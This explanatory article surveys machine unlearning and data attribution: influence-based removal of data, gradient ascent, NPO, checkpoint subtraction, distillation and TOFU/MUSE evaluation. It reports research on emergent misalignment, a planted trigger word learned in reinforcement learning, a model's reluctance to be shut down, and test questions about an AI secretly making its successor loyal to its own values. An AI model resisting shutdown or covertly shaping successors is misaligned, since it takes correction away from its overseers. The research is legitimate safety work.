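The earlier *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) edits the trained network instead of retraining it. The researchers paired photographs of people with the same hair colour but the opposite sex that were otherwise as similar as possible. They adjusted only the last layer, to approximate the effect of replacing one photograph in each pair with the other. Worst-group accuracy on blond hair rose from 47% to 87% in about three minutes, while a retraining method reached 84% in eight hours.

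On a simpler task with coloured digits, Chen and colleagues tried both subtracting the influence of the harmful examples and swapping those examples for their opposites. Both methods raised accuracy from 65% to about 91%, so the choice of reference hardly mattered there. The method did less well on the language model GPT-2, where the score for racial stereotypes moved from 58.9 to 60.4, further from the neutral value of 50. These tests measured whether bias fell, not whether the edited model matched a retrained one.

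### Why a world without the injustice needs a causal model

To say what the hiring records would have looked like without discrimination, the company needs a model of how sex affects schooling, experience, applications and employers' decisions. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, 2017) uses such models to define a predictor as fair to a person if its prediction would have had the same distribution had the person belonged to another group. Checking this takes three steps.

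1. Use the causal model to infer the person's hidden characteristics from the known facts about them.
2. Change the person's group and keep the hidden characteristics.
3. Recompute everything that the group affects, and give the new facts to the predictor.

Suppose an applicant's years of experience equal a hidden quantity, "drive", plus 3 if the applicant is a man, because employers gave men more chances. A woman with 4 years of experience has a drive of 4, and would have had 7 years of experience as a man. A predictor that ranks applicants by experience and ignores sex would rate her differently as a man, so it is unfair by this definition.

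The same predictor passes a simpler test that changes only the sex recorded on the form, because her 4 years stay the same. Chen and colleagues quote Kusner and colleagues' definition but explain it as holding the other attributes fixed, which is the simpler test. The two tests agree only if sex affects nothing else in the data.

The answer also depends on men's advantage being three years. If it were one year, she would have had five years of experience as a man. The hiring records alone aren't enough to determine the size of the advantage, because nobody observes drive, and men and women might differ in experience for other reasons.

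Even a correct causal model of this kind moves one woman into the men's position and leaves society unequal, so it wouldn't describe a just world. Without the discrimination, women might have gained three years of experience, or men might have had less because they would have had to compete with women for the same jobs. The company would have to choose one of these histories before generating any training data.

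In a 2019 article on detecting racial discrimination, Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that one can't change a person's race while keeping the rest of the person the same. Being Black in the United States is partly a matter of social position, history and how other people treat you, so an analyst who holds all of that fixed is no longer changing race. Deciding which differences count as discrimination then requires a moral and social account of race, which a causal diagram can't supply.

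Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart reach a similar conclusion in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), drawing on the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis. They argue that social categories often can't be manipulated in the way these counterfactuals require, so there may be no fact about whether the counterfactuals are true. They ask anyone who uses such a counterfactual to state what they think the social category is.

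These objections have less force against narrower changes. Changing only the name on an application is well defined, but it measures only reactions to the name. The objections also don't apply to a model retrained without 150 listed applications. The company would do better to specify that model, or one trained on rebalanced data, and defend the choice openly than to claim to know what a just society would have produced.

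### Bias scores from different seeds

The reference model's bias will vary between training runs, whichever reference the company chooses. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, measured this variation with five pretraining runs of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she".

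The scores for individual professions had a correlation of about 0.60 between two runs, so one run's scores explain only about 36% of the variance in another's. Tang and Jiang averaged each score over many saved versions from the later part of training, so momentary fluctuations are unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between runs. If a debiasing method appears to make "engineer" more neutral in one retrained model, the change may be due to the new random seed.

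Averaging over runs makes the scores more consistent: if the correlation between single runs is 0.60, the standard formula for averages predicts a correlation of about 0.88 between two averages of five runs each. Bias summed over all professions may vary less than the score for one profession, but van der Wal and colleagues found that overall gender-bias scores also varied widely between seeds.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned two pretrained models with three random seeds each. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than general-knowledge test scores, and for some biases one seed gave a score near zero while another gave a much higher score. Scores averaged over the three seeds correlated at only 0.49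 and 0.59 with those of the original developers' fine-tuned versions, although some of the difference comes from a less resource-intensive training method.

Itzhak and colleagues also swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, so a team that searches only the fine-tuning data may miss the source of the biases. The swap can't show that pretraining data cause the biases, because the two pretrained models also differed in design and there was only one pretraining run of each.

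### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

Researchers have applied the same five steps to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrow harmful examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, they fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, many unrelated to careers. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted those below 3 as misaligned. Fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from under 5% to about 45%.

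They tried several ways of removing a fifth of the examples. For each, they retrained the model 12 times, using every combination of four initialisations and three data orders. The classifier in the table is WildGuard, which detects harmful text.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Most harmful according to the classifier | About 45% |
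| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to the classifier | About 47% |

Removal by influence therefore beat both random removal and the classifier. Comparing two sets of 12 runs is usually enough to detect a difference of 5 points if the standard deviation of single runs is at most about 4.4 points. The gap of nearly 15 points between removing the most and least influential examples is much less likely to be noise, and the researchers found gaps in the same direction with bad advice about cars and education. The results hardly changed when they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant.

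Even the best removal left about 40% of answers misaligned, compared with fewer than 5% for a model never trained on the bad advice. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, was enough to produce roughly the full effect, and removing a fifth of the examples leaves 16 times that many. Because the examples are interchangeable, a team that wants the behaviour of the never-trained model has to remove nearly all of them.

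The classifier's task was difficult because every example was bad advice. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of good advice, the classifier separated the two almost perfectly and reduced misalignment about as much as the influence scores did. The influence scores separated good from bad less accurately but still worked slightly better, apparently because they picked out the bad examples that contributed most to misalignment.

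It isn't clear what makes an example influential. One of the most influential examples was advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

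*Concept Influence* measures how training examples affect a direction inside the network, instead of how they affect particular replies. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity that goes with "evil" answers, then estimate how much each training example strengthens it. They tested the method on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, by removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining. It outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four.

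A much faster method, which measures only how strongly each example activates the pattern, often did about as well. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took about 1,160 seconds. But it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mistaken mathematics, where the harmful examples look nothing like the "evil" answers they lead to. The gradient-based methods were more reliable there, which is the best reason to use them even though they are slower.

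The low-compute method also gave the best result on a dataset of real conversations with assistants. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised an "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training only on the 5% that the method ranked safest gave the same 67 and an "evil" score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the "evil" score may come from fine-tuning less, so the fair comparison is with a random 5%. Confirming a difference of one or two points also requires several seeds.

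### When the model learned the behaviour from its own answers

Finding the cause is harder in reinforcement learning, where the training examples are the model's own answers and removing some of them can change what it does next. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause to test whether attribution could find that cause. Nautiyal first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT", then gave extra reward to some answers containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps.

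In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rewarded answers. The share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing an equal number of random answers changed nothing on any seed. The rewarded answers therefore caused part of the behaviour, although each test had only 20 prompts.

Attribution methods then searched for these answers without labels identifying them. About 40% of their selections were correct, compared with 9% for random guessing. But a control that ranked training steps only by the size of their updates, with no information about the behaviour, did as well or better on two of the three seeds.

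This is because the training algorithm generates several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The extra reward created differences between answers, which made the updates larger. The methods had therefore mostly found the steps with large updates rather than the answers that taught the model this behaviour.

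Nautiyal also tested whether a method could rank an answer with the behaviour above one without it, given the same prompt. Random guessing succeeds half the time. Corrected for the fluency of each answer, the attribution method's success rates on the models from the three seeds were 49%, 62% and 63%, and the size-based control's were 73%, 52% and 74%. With a new set of answers from the second model, the attribution method's rate fell from 62% to 53%. A single run could therefore have suggested either that attribution works or that it doesn't.

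The behaviour itself also varied between the three models, which produced "QZXBT" on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts despite identical settings. These results come from one small model and one artificial behaviour, and larger models may differ. But a planted word should be easier to trace than a habit such as flattery, whose causes may be spread widely through the training data. Nautiyal cites Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that the causes of sycophancy were so scattered that filtering them out would remove much of the data.

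### Filtering text about misaligned AI

Grosse and colleagues traced a model's reluctance to be shut down to a science-fiction scene about a computer named Hal, but did not retrain the model without it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing that link by removing almost all text about AI, including stories about characters like Hal. Their filter searched for listed words and phrases and removed 9.3% of the documents used in the main part of pretraining. They replaced these by repeating some of the remaining documents, then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch.

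Researchers tested the filtered model and an unfiltered one on questions in which an AI chooses between two actions, one aligned with its developers' wishes and one not. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Before any training as an assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a separate set of questions drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%. Ignorance of AI is unlikely to explain the filtered model's lower rates, because a model that was guessing would choose the misaligned action half the time.

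The gap narrowed after both models trained on example conversations and on preferences between answers. With no further instructions, the unfiltered model then chose the misaligned action 35% of the time and the filtered model 31%. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 28%.

Because each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, Tice and colleagues did only one per condition. Their error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not different seeds. Chang and colleagues found that refusal rates had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between models trained on the same data recipe. If the same were true here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The 14-point gap before assistant training would be nearly three times that, but the later gaps of 4 and 6 points could easily be noise.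 This comparison is only a rough guide, because Tice and colleagues used larger models and a different test.

Another result is a reason for caution about the smaller gaps. Tice and colleagues trained a model on all the original text plus invented documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of its pretraining data. Before assistant training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, slightly more often than the unfiltered model. After assistant training, it did so less often than the unfiltered model, 27% of the time compared with 35%. They suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. Chance differences between the two runs could also explain part of the reversal.

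Adding text worked much better than removing it. With a similar amount of invented text about AI systems behaving well, and no filtering, the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time before assistant training, compared with 31% for the filtered model and 45% for the unfiltered model. Its rate was 6% on the textbook questions, for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents. A developer who only wants a better-behaved model would choose this one. But it is further than the unfiltered model from meeting a specification that asks for a model never trained on text about AI.

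## Moving an existing model towards the reference

The company isn't going to repeat all of its training, so the safety team wants to change the existing assistant until it answers like a model never trained on the virus documents. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training takes small steps that lower the model's loss on each example. Gradient ascent takes steps that raise the loss on the forget set, in the hope of undoing what the model learned from it.

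In the toy example, the slope of the loss on the 9 is θ − 9, where θ is the model. With a step size of 0.5, each ascent step adds half of that slope to the model. The first step moves the model from 5 to 3, the centre of the reference. But the slope is now steeper, so the second step moves the model to 0 and the third to −4.5. The model's distance from 9 grows by half at every step, without limit.

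This calculation doesn't identify 3 as the place to stop, because the right stopping point depends on the retained data, which the calculation never uses. If the data were 1 and 9, as in the earlier example, the mean would still be 5, but the right stopping point would be 1.

*Attribute-to-Delete* calls this the missing-targets problem. The loss on a forgotten example should rise only as far as it would in a model retrained without the forget set, and the company doesn't know how far that is. The target also differs between examples. It is high for the cat labelled "chair" and low for an ordinary cat photograph. The researchers tracked individual images under SCRUB, a method that raises the loss on the forget set while preserving performance on the retain set. No single stopping time suited all the images, because they reached their targets at different times and many then overshot.

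In language models, overshooting can produce gibberish. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, trained a model on facts about invented authors, then asked which of one author's books drew most on his father's work as a radiologist. A model retrained without that author made up a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". The original model gives the gibberish a lower probability than the made-up title, so a method that scores text only by how unlikely it is under that model will score the gibberish higher.

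Aiming for ignorance is also a mistake when the retrained model would not be ignorant. *Attribute-to-Delete* found that many unlearning methods did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) reports that a model pushed to predict a deleted year like random noise does not match one retrained without that year.

### Slowing the ascent

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace the collapse to the size of the ascent steps, which don't shrink once the model has forgotten an example. Let r be the probability that the model now gives the forgotten answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Their method, NPO, minimises

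(2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

over the forget set. Each step is then an ordinary ascent step multiplied by the weight

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the method takes a full ascent step. As the forgotten answer becomes less likely, w falls towards 0. The constant β controls how quickly w falls, and as β approaches 0 the method becomes plain ascent.

In the toy example, both methods move from 5 to 3 in the first step. With β at 0.1, NPO then moves to about 1.4, 0.6 and 0.1, while plain ascent moves to 0, −4.5 and −11.25. With β at 1, NPO's second step is tiny and the model stays at almost exactly 3. That matches the reference here, but the model would also end up at 3 with the data 1 and 9, where the reference is 1. NPO slows the model down but doesn't determine where it should stop.

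Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps, while under NPO it grows only logarithmically. This gives the company much more time to stop training before the model collapses.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, with a language model of 7 billion parameters. When they removed 1% of the authors, plain ascent came closest to the retrained model at its sixth step and then quickly got worse. When they removed 10%, only NPO combined with further training on the retained authors stayed close to the retrained model while keeping most of its general ability. The extra training also improved the match on the forgotten authors, up to a point. They suggest that the extra training preserves the form of the answers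 while NPO changes the facts.

With more weight on the retained authors, the method could even remove 90% of the data. However, the forgetting score compares each model with a retrained one, and Zhang and colleagues reported each method's results at the point where that score peaked. A company without a retrained model couldn't choose its stopping point this way.

Training on retained data doesn't guarantee that a model treats those data as the reference would. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the directions in which unlearning and retraining move a model. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative score means they are at least partly opposed. SCRUB scored 0.93 on forgotten examples but −0.28 on retained ones, where two of the other six methods also scored below zero. A separately retrained model scored 0.96 on forgotten examples and 0.54 on retained ones, so variation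 between retraining runs explains some of the mismatch on retained examples, but not the negative scores.

Gradient ascent may not save much time over retraining. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) studies a simple model that can rely on either a genuine feature or a misleading shortcut. It proves that the time gradient ascent takes to match a retrained model's balance between the two can be arbitrarily close to the time retraining takes.

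Lu and colleagues avoid needing the missing targets by training a classifier to estimate whose data a reply came from. They then use reinforcement learning to lower the estimated probability that it came from someone who asked for deletion. The target probability is zero for every example. In the radiologist case, the original model's answer scored 0.9998, the retrained model's 0.006 and the gibberish 0.28, so this objective rewards the made-up title most.

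But a score of zero only describes what a reply should not resemble. Lu and colleagues acknowledge they can't directly show that reaching zero means perfect unlearning. Zero could even be the wrong target for the safety team, because a model that learned some virology from textbooks may give answers that resemble the virus documents.

### Training towards predicted answers

If the team knew how the reference would answer, it could train the assistant to give those answers. *Attribute-to-Delete* first tests this idea through a procedure it calls oracle matching, which uses a retrained model that is already available. The procedure trains the original model to reproduce the retrained model's outputs on all the forgotten examples and a sample of the retained ones. In the toy example, the target is 3, and the steps get smaller as the model approaches it.

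The researchers tried this on two kinds of image classifier, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Oracle matching brought their output distributions close together using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Retraining from scratch needed more than 60% of its usual length to match the reference equally well on the forget set. Once the model had reached the targets for an image, that image generally stayed unlearned, so the stopping time mattered much less. A sample of retained images about 4% the size of the dataset was enough for the match to extend to most of the other retained images.

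A smaller experiment shows why the forgotten examples have to be included. The researchers fitted a linear model with 400 parameters to 100 points, then removed five of them. Combining gradient ascent on those five with ordinary training on the rest moved the model quickly towards the right answer, but it then diverged, as in the toy example. Matching the retrained model's outputs only on the retained points made almost no progress, because almost all of the necessary change was in directions that those points don't constrain.

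Oracle matching is circular as a practical method, since it requires the retrained model. Datamodel matching replaces that model's outputs with predictions from data attribution:

predicted output = original model's output − sum of the influences of the forgotten examples

The original model is then trained towards these predictions. Because each prediction starts from that model's own output, models from different runs get different targets and keep some of their natural variation. On the image classifiers, this worked nearly as well as using the real outputs.

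Any error in the predictions becomes an error in the final model. In the toy example, the method would settle at 3.67 with the influence-function estimate, and at 0.5 with the linear datamodel fitted to pairs of numbers, which gives the 9 a weight of 4.5. In either case the model would stop moving, which might be mistaken for success.

The headline figures also leave out the compute needed to make the predictions. *Attribute-to-Delete* fitted its datamodels by training between 1,000 and 40,000 models on subsets of the data. It treats this as a one-time computation, spread over many deletion requests. A version using TRAK needed a thousand times less compute for its predictions and still beat the earlier methods, though it matched the reference less closely than the datamodel version did. But the researchers estimate that even the most efficient attribution methods need at least about as much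 compute as training the original model, so a company with a single forget set might as well retrain.

The method is also harder to apply to language models. The classifiers chose among a few categories, but a language model chooses among thousands of tokens at every position, and predicting a target for each would take a lot of computation. Other papers obtain targets differently. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) selects a small set of related examples to help produce them, without using a retrained model to make the selection. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to adjust a language model's predictions, then trains the language model to reproduce the adjusted predictions on the forget set.

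### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) uses a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the forget set to estimate how that data later changed the model.

1. Train the checkpoint on the forget set.
2. Subtract the checkpoint's weights from the resulting weights. The difference is the "forget vector".
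3. Multiply the forget vector by a number, α, and subtract it from the final model's weights.

An optional step adds a similar vector for a sample of retained data. The checkpoint would be a poor substitute for the final model because it lacks everything the model learned afterwards.

Suppose the toy model was at 3 before training on the 9. One training step of size 0.5 on the 9 moves the checkpoint to 6, so the forget vector is 3. Subtracting all of it from the final model gives 5 − 3 = 2, and subtracting two thirds of it gives 3. Subtraction moves the model in the right direction, but someone still has to choose α, the fraction to subtract, so the problem of the missing target is only partly solved.

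Rezaei and colleagues removed information about a tenth of the TOFU authors from an 8-billion-parameter model. Another language model judged whether its reply to each question about those authors was closest to the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several false answers.

| Model | Not closest to the true answer | Closest to the retrained model's answer | Kept knowledge of other authors |
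|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 2% | 100% |
| Retrained | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Checkpoint method | 82% | 46% | 91% |
| NPO | 75% | 38% | 83% |
| RMU | 86% | 12% | 99% |

RMU, which disrupts the network's internal activity on the forget set, looks best if the aim is only to hide the facts and keep the rest. But a model treated with RMU often refuses to answer when the retrained model would have made something up. The checkpoint method matched the retrained model most often, though on fewer than half the questions. The 98% in the middle column is too high a standard because it compares the retrained model with its own answers. A second retrained model would probably invent different details and score much lower.

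The clearest success was in removing false information. After training on false documents about well-known people and things, the model answered 44% of questions about them correctly, compared with 65% for a model never trained on the documents. The checkpoint method restored accuracy to 64%, while the best other method reached 49%.

With a different 7-billion-parameter model, checkpoints saved hundreds of billions of tokens before the forget set still worked well on TOFU, but much older ones did worse. In a test on removing books, older checkpoints also made the model overshoot the retrained model. The retrained model scored 0.45 on a measure of how recognisable the removed books were as training data, while the model corrected with one old checkpoint scored 0.04. Rezaei and colleagues' tables count any score below the retrained model's as fully successful, which hides this overshoot.

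The method suits a company that added the unwanted data late and kept its checkpoints. The virus documents were probably scattered throughout pretraining, so the only checkpoint from before all of them may be close to random. The company would also need a record of when it trained the model on each document.

### When the order of training changes the result

The assistant went through several stages of training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove that such staged training limits what methods that use only the forget set can achieve. The proof concerns gradient ascent on linear models with more parameters than training examples.

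1. Train one model on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another on B and then on A. Each stage fits its data while staying close to the previous weights, so the two models almost certainly end with different weights.
2. Apply the same gradient ascent to both, on the same forget set. When one update is subtracted from the other, the forgotten labels cancel, which leaves

new gap = (I + M) × old gap

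Here the gap is the difference between the two models' weights, I is the identity matrix, and M = (2η/k) × XᵀX. X holds the inputs of the k forgotten examples, and η is the step size.

3. M stretches the gap in the directions that the forgotten examples occupy and does nothing in the others. The two models almost certainly differ in at least one of the stretched directions, so the gap grows exponentially with the number of steps.
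4. On enough test examples, the gap between the models' predictions also grows exponentially. If both models were close to the same retrained model, they would be close to each other. Once they are far apart, at least one of them must have missed it.

Suppose training in a different order had left the toy model at 5.2 instead of 5. Each step of ascent with a step size of 0.5 multiplies the gap of 0.2 by 1.5, so the gap is 0.3 after one step and about 11.5 after ten.

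The safety team's specification fixes the order of the stages, so each model could have its own reference, retrained in that model's order. The problem would remain, because the two references stay a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. But gradient ascent eventually moves even a single model away from every sensible target, and the theorem guarantees failure only after enough steps. A careful developer would try to stop earlier, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how soon the models diverge.

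Yu and colleagues tested this on five language models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on four datasets in sequence, covering general instructions, facts about the TOFU authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They repeated the training with the refusals first, second, third and last, which gave 20 models. They then tried to make each one unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities.

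The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusing. A higher number means more forgetting.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

The numbers for the two largest models are smaller partly because Yu and colleagues used a lower learning rate for them. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. The side effects also depended on the order. After gradient ascent, Qwen 14B's accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 6 points for one order and fell by 23 for another.

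The order of training even affected the kind of forgetting. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter model two ways of agreeing to each of 40 unsafe requests and one way of refusing, in all six possible orders. They then made it unlearn one of the two ways of agreeing. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted response first, the other way of agreeing also became unlikely. In the other four, only the targeted response did.

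Most of these results come from one run per order, so some of the differences may be retraining noise. For Qwen 1.5B, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds, and the paths for different orders were clearly separate in the first few steps. The experiments show that history affects the outcome, but they don't show how far any model ended up from its reference, because Yu and colleagues never compared the unlearned models with retrained ones.

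Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties:

- **Retrain equivalence.** The modified model behaves like one retrained without the forget set.
- **Locality.** The method uses only gradients computed on the forget set.
- **Path independence.** The method works without information about the order of training.

This is broader than the theorem, which covers only gradient ascent on linear models. The evidence for NPO is experimental. Yu and colleagues also exclude from their result methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or carry a certificate. Most of the promising methods are excluded for one of these reasons. Oracle and datamodel matching use retained examples, and certified unlearning trains on them with added noise. The checkpoint method uses part of the model's history, so it is not path-independent. The safety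 team should therefore not expect a good result from a method that needs only the assistant and a list of documents.

### The same answers from different weights

Even if the team solves the problem of missing targets and the assistant answers every question as the reference would, it may still have the unwanted knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The second model is the reference for removing Korean, because it was never trained on Korean.

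They then trained two more networks to reproduce the English-only model's predictions on both languages. Training one network on another's predictions is called distillation. One network started from the original bilingual model and the other from random weights, and both came to match the English-only model almost perfectly.

Lee and colleagues next trained all three on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded each one's fastest result. The network that had started from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model. The network that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were the same when the researchers removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

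Oracle matching had therefore changed the bilingual model's behaviour without removing everything it had learned. Poor targets are unlikely to explain this, because the targets came from the reference itself. A fresh network starts with no knowledge of Korean in its weights, and training it on the English-only model's predictions doesn't add any.

Lee and colleagues also tried the procedure without a retrained model. They used existing methods to suppress the unwanted skill in the original model, then distilled the suppressed model into a fresh network. The fresh network relearned the skill more slowly than the suppressed model in every case, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result was weakest for arithmetic with RMU as the suppression method. The suppressed model still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% under the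 best method, and its predictions may have passed on some of the skill. Leaving virus documents out of the distillation text might not be enough either, because a teacher trained on them can pass on their contents through its predictions on harmless text.

### Adding noise before distillation

Distilling into a new network means training that network from scratch. To reduce the compute this requires, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, a method that damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it.

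1. Suppress the unwanted skill with an existing unlearning method.
2. Make a copy of the suppressed model and mix its weights with noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random weights

3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's predictions, until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained material or has gone through the training data once.

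At α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and with α and β both at 1 it is a fresh network. More damage makes the unwanted skill harder to relearn but takes more training to repair. For Korean, the gain in resistance to relearning was roughly proportional to the extra compute. α mattered much more than β, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. If full retraining costs $75 million, as estimated earlier, UNDO would still cost $45 million to $60 million. The method saves more on labelling, because it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while a perfect filter has to sort all of it. A company that already plans to distil its model into a cheaper one could suppress the unwanted knowledge first at little extra cost.

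The method has done less well on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The knowledge became harder to relearn under a range of attacks, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about 4.9%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

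UNDO also copies its answers from the suppressed model, and those may differ from the reference's. One suppression method trains a model to assign equal probability to every token when it processes forbidden text. An assistant treated this way would resist relearning, as the specification requires, but it could fail at virology questions that a retrained model would answer correctly from textbooks. To get both the resistance and the answers right, the team would have to distil accurate predictions of the reference's answers into a fresh or heavily damaged network, and nobody can yet make such predictions reliably for a large language model.

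## Testing whether a model has reached the reference

The safety team has to test both the assistant's outputs and what the model still retains internally from the data. It needs to run each test on a model retrained without that data too, or it won't know what score to aim for.

### Comparing answers with those of a retrained model

TOFU, the set of questions about 200 invented authors, includes a test of this kind. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tune one language model on all the authors and another on all except those to be forgotten. Pretraining can't have taught either model about invented people, so producing a reference requires repeating only the fine-tuning.

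For each question about a forgotten author, they calculate

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability that the model gives an answer, and the length is the number of tokens in that answer. Adjusting for length keeps long answers from looking unlikely merely because they have more tokens. The "right answer" is a paraphrase, because a model may favour the exact wording it was trained on. For example, one question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. A model that knows she writes historical fiction gives "romance" a lower probability than the right answer, so the ratio is below 1. For a model that knows nothing about her, the ratio is likely to be closer to 1. Maini and colleagues avoid raw probabilities because these can differ even between two models retrained with different seeds.

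The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. For each possible cut-off, the test computes the share of questions on which each model's ratio falls below it. The largest difference between the two shares is called D. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. The unlearned model passes if the p-value is above 0.05.

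A model can pass this test even if it no longer works. On the larger forget sets, the models that scored well had become unusable, so Maini and colleagues report the p-value alongside a measure of the model's remaining knowledge. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the result also changes significantly when the test uses the original right answers instead of the paraphrases.

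### A pass that comes from a small sample

A high p-value can mean that two models are alike or that there were too few questions to show a difference. With n questions for each model, the p-value falls below 0.05 when

D > 1.36 × √(2/n)

Maini and colleagues compared their retrained models with the base language model, which had not trained on any of the invented authors. The reference differs from the base model because it has trained on the authors to be kept. Maini and colleagues published the p-values, and the gaps in the table follow from their formula.

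| Authors to forget | Questions | D | D needed to fail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.250 | 0.304 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.145 | 0.136 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.127 | 0.096 | 0.003 |

The base model passes only with 40 questions, where the gap is largest. Detecting a gap of 0.127 takes about 230 questions.

A very large sample causes the opposite problem, because even a small gap can fail the test. With the safety team's thousand questions, a gap of 0.061 is enough. Two retrained models could differ by that much just because their seeds differ, and the p-value doesn't account for this because it covers only the chance variation from the choice of questions. The team should instead compare the assistant's D with the D values between pairs of retrained models, using enough questions to detect a gap it cares about.

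### Whether the forgotten text still looks familiar

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on 7-billion-parameter language models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. One of its six criteria uses a membership inference attack, an attempt to infer from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data.

The attack measures how familiar a text looks to the model. The researchers apply it to the forgotten articles and to similar articles that none of the models trained on. They then calculate the AUC, which here is the chance that a random forgotten article looks less familiar than a random unused one. The final score is

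privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

The retrained news model had an AUC of 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected of a model that trained on neither group. The original model's AUC was almost 0 because nearly every forgotten article looked more familiar than the unused ones, so its leakage score was about −100%. A large positive score means that the forgotten articles look stranger than articles the model has never seen, which also reveals that something happened to them. Lee, Huang and colleagues accept scores within 5% of zero.

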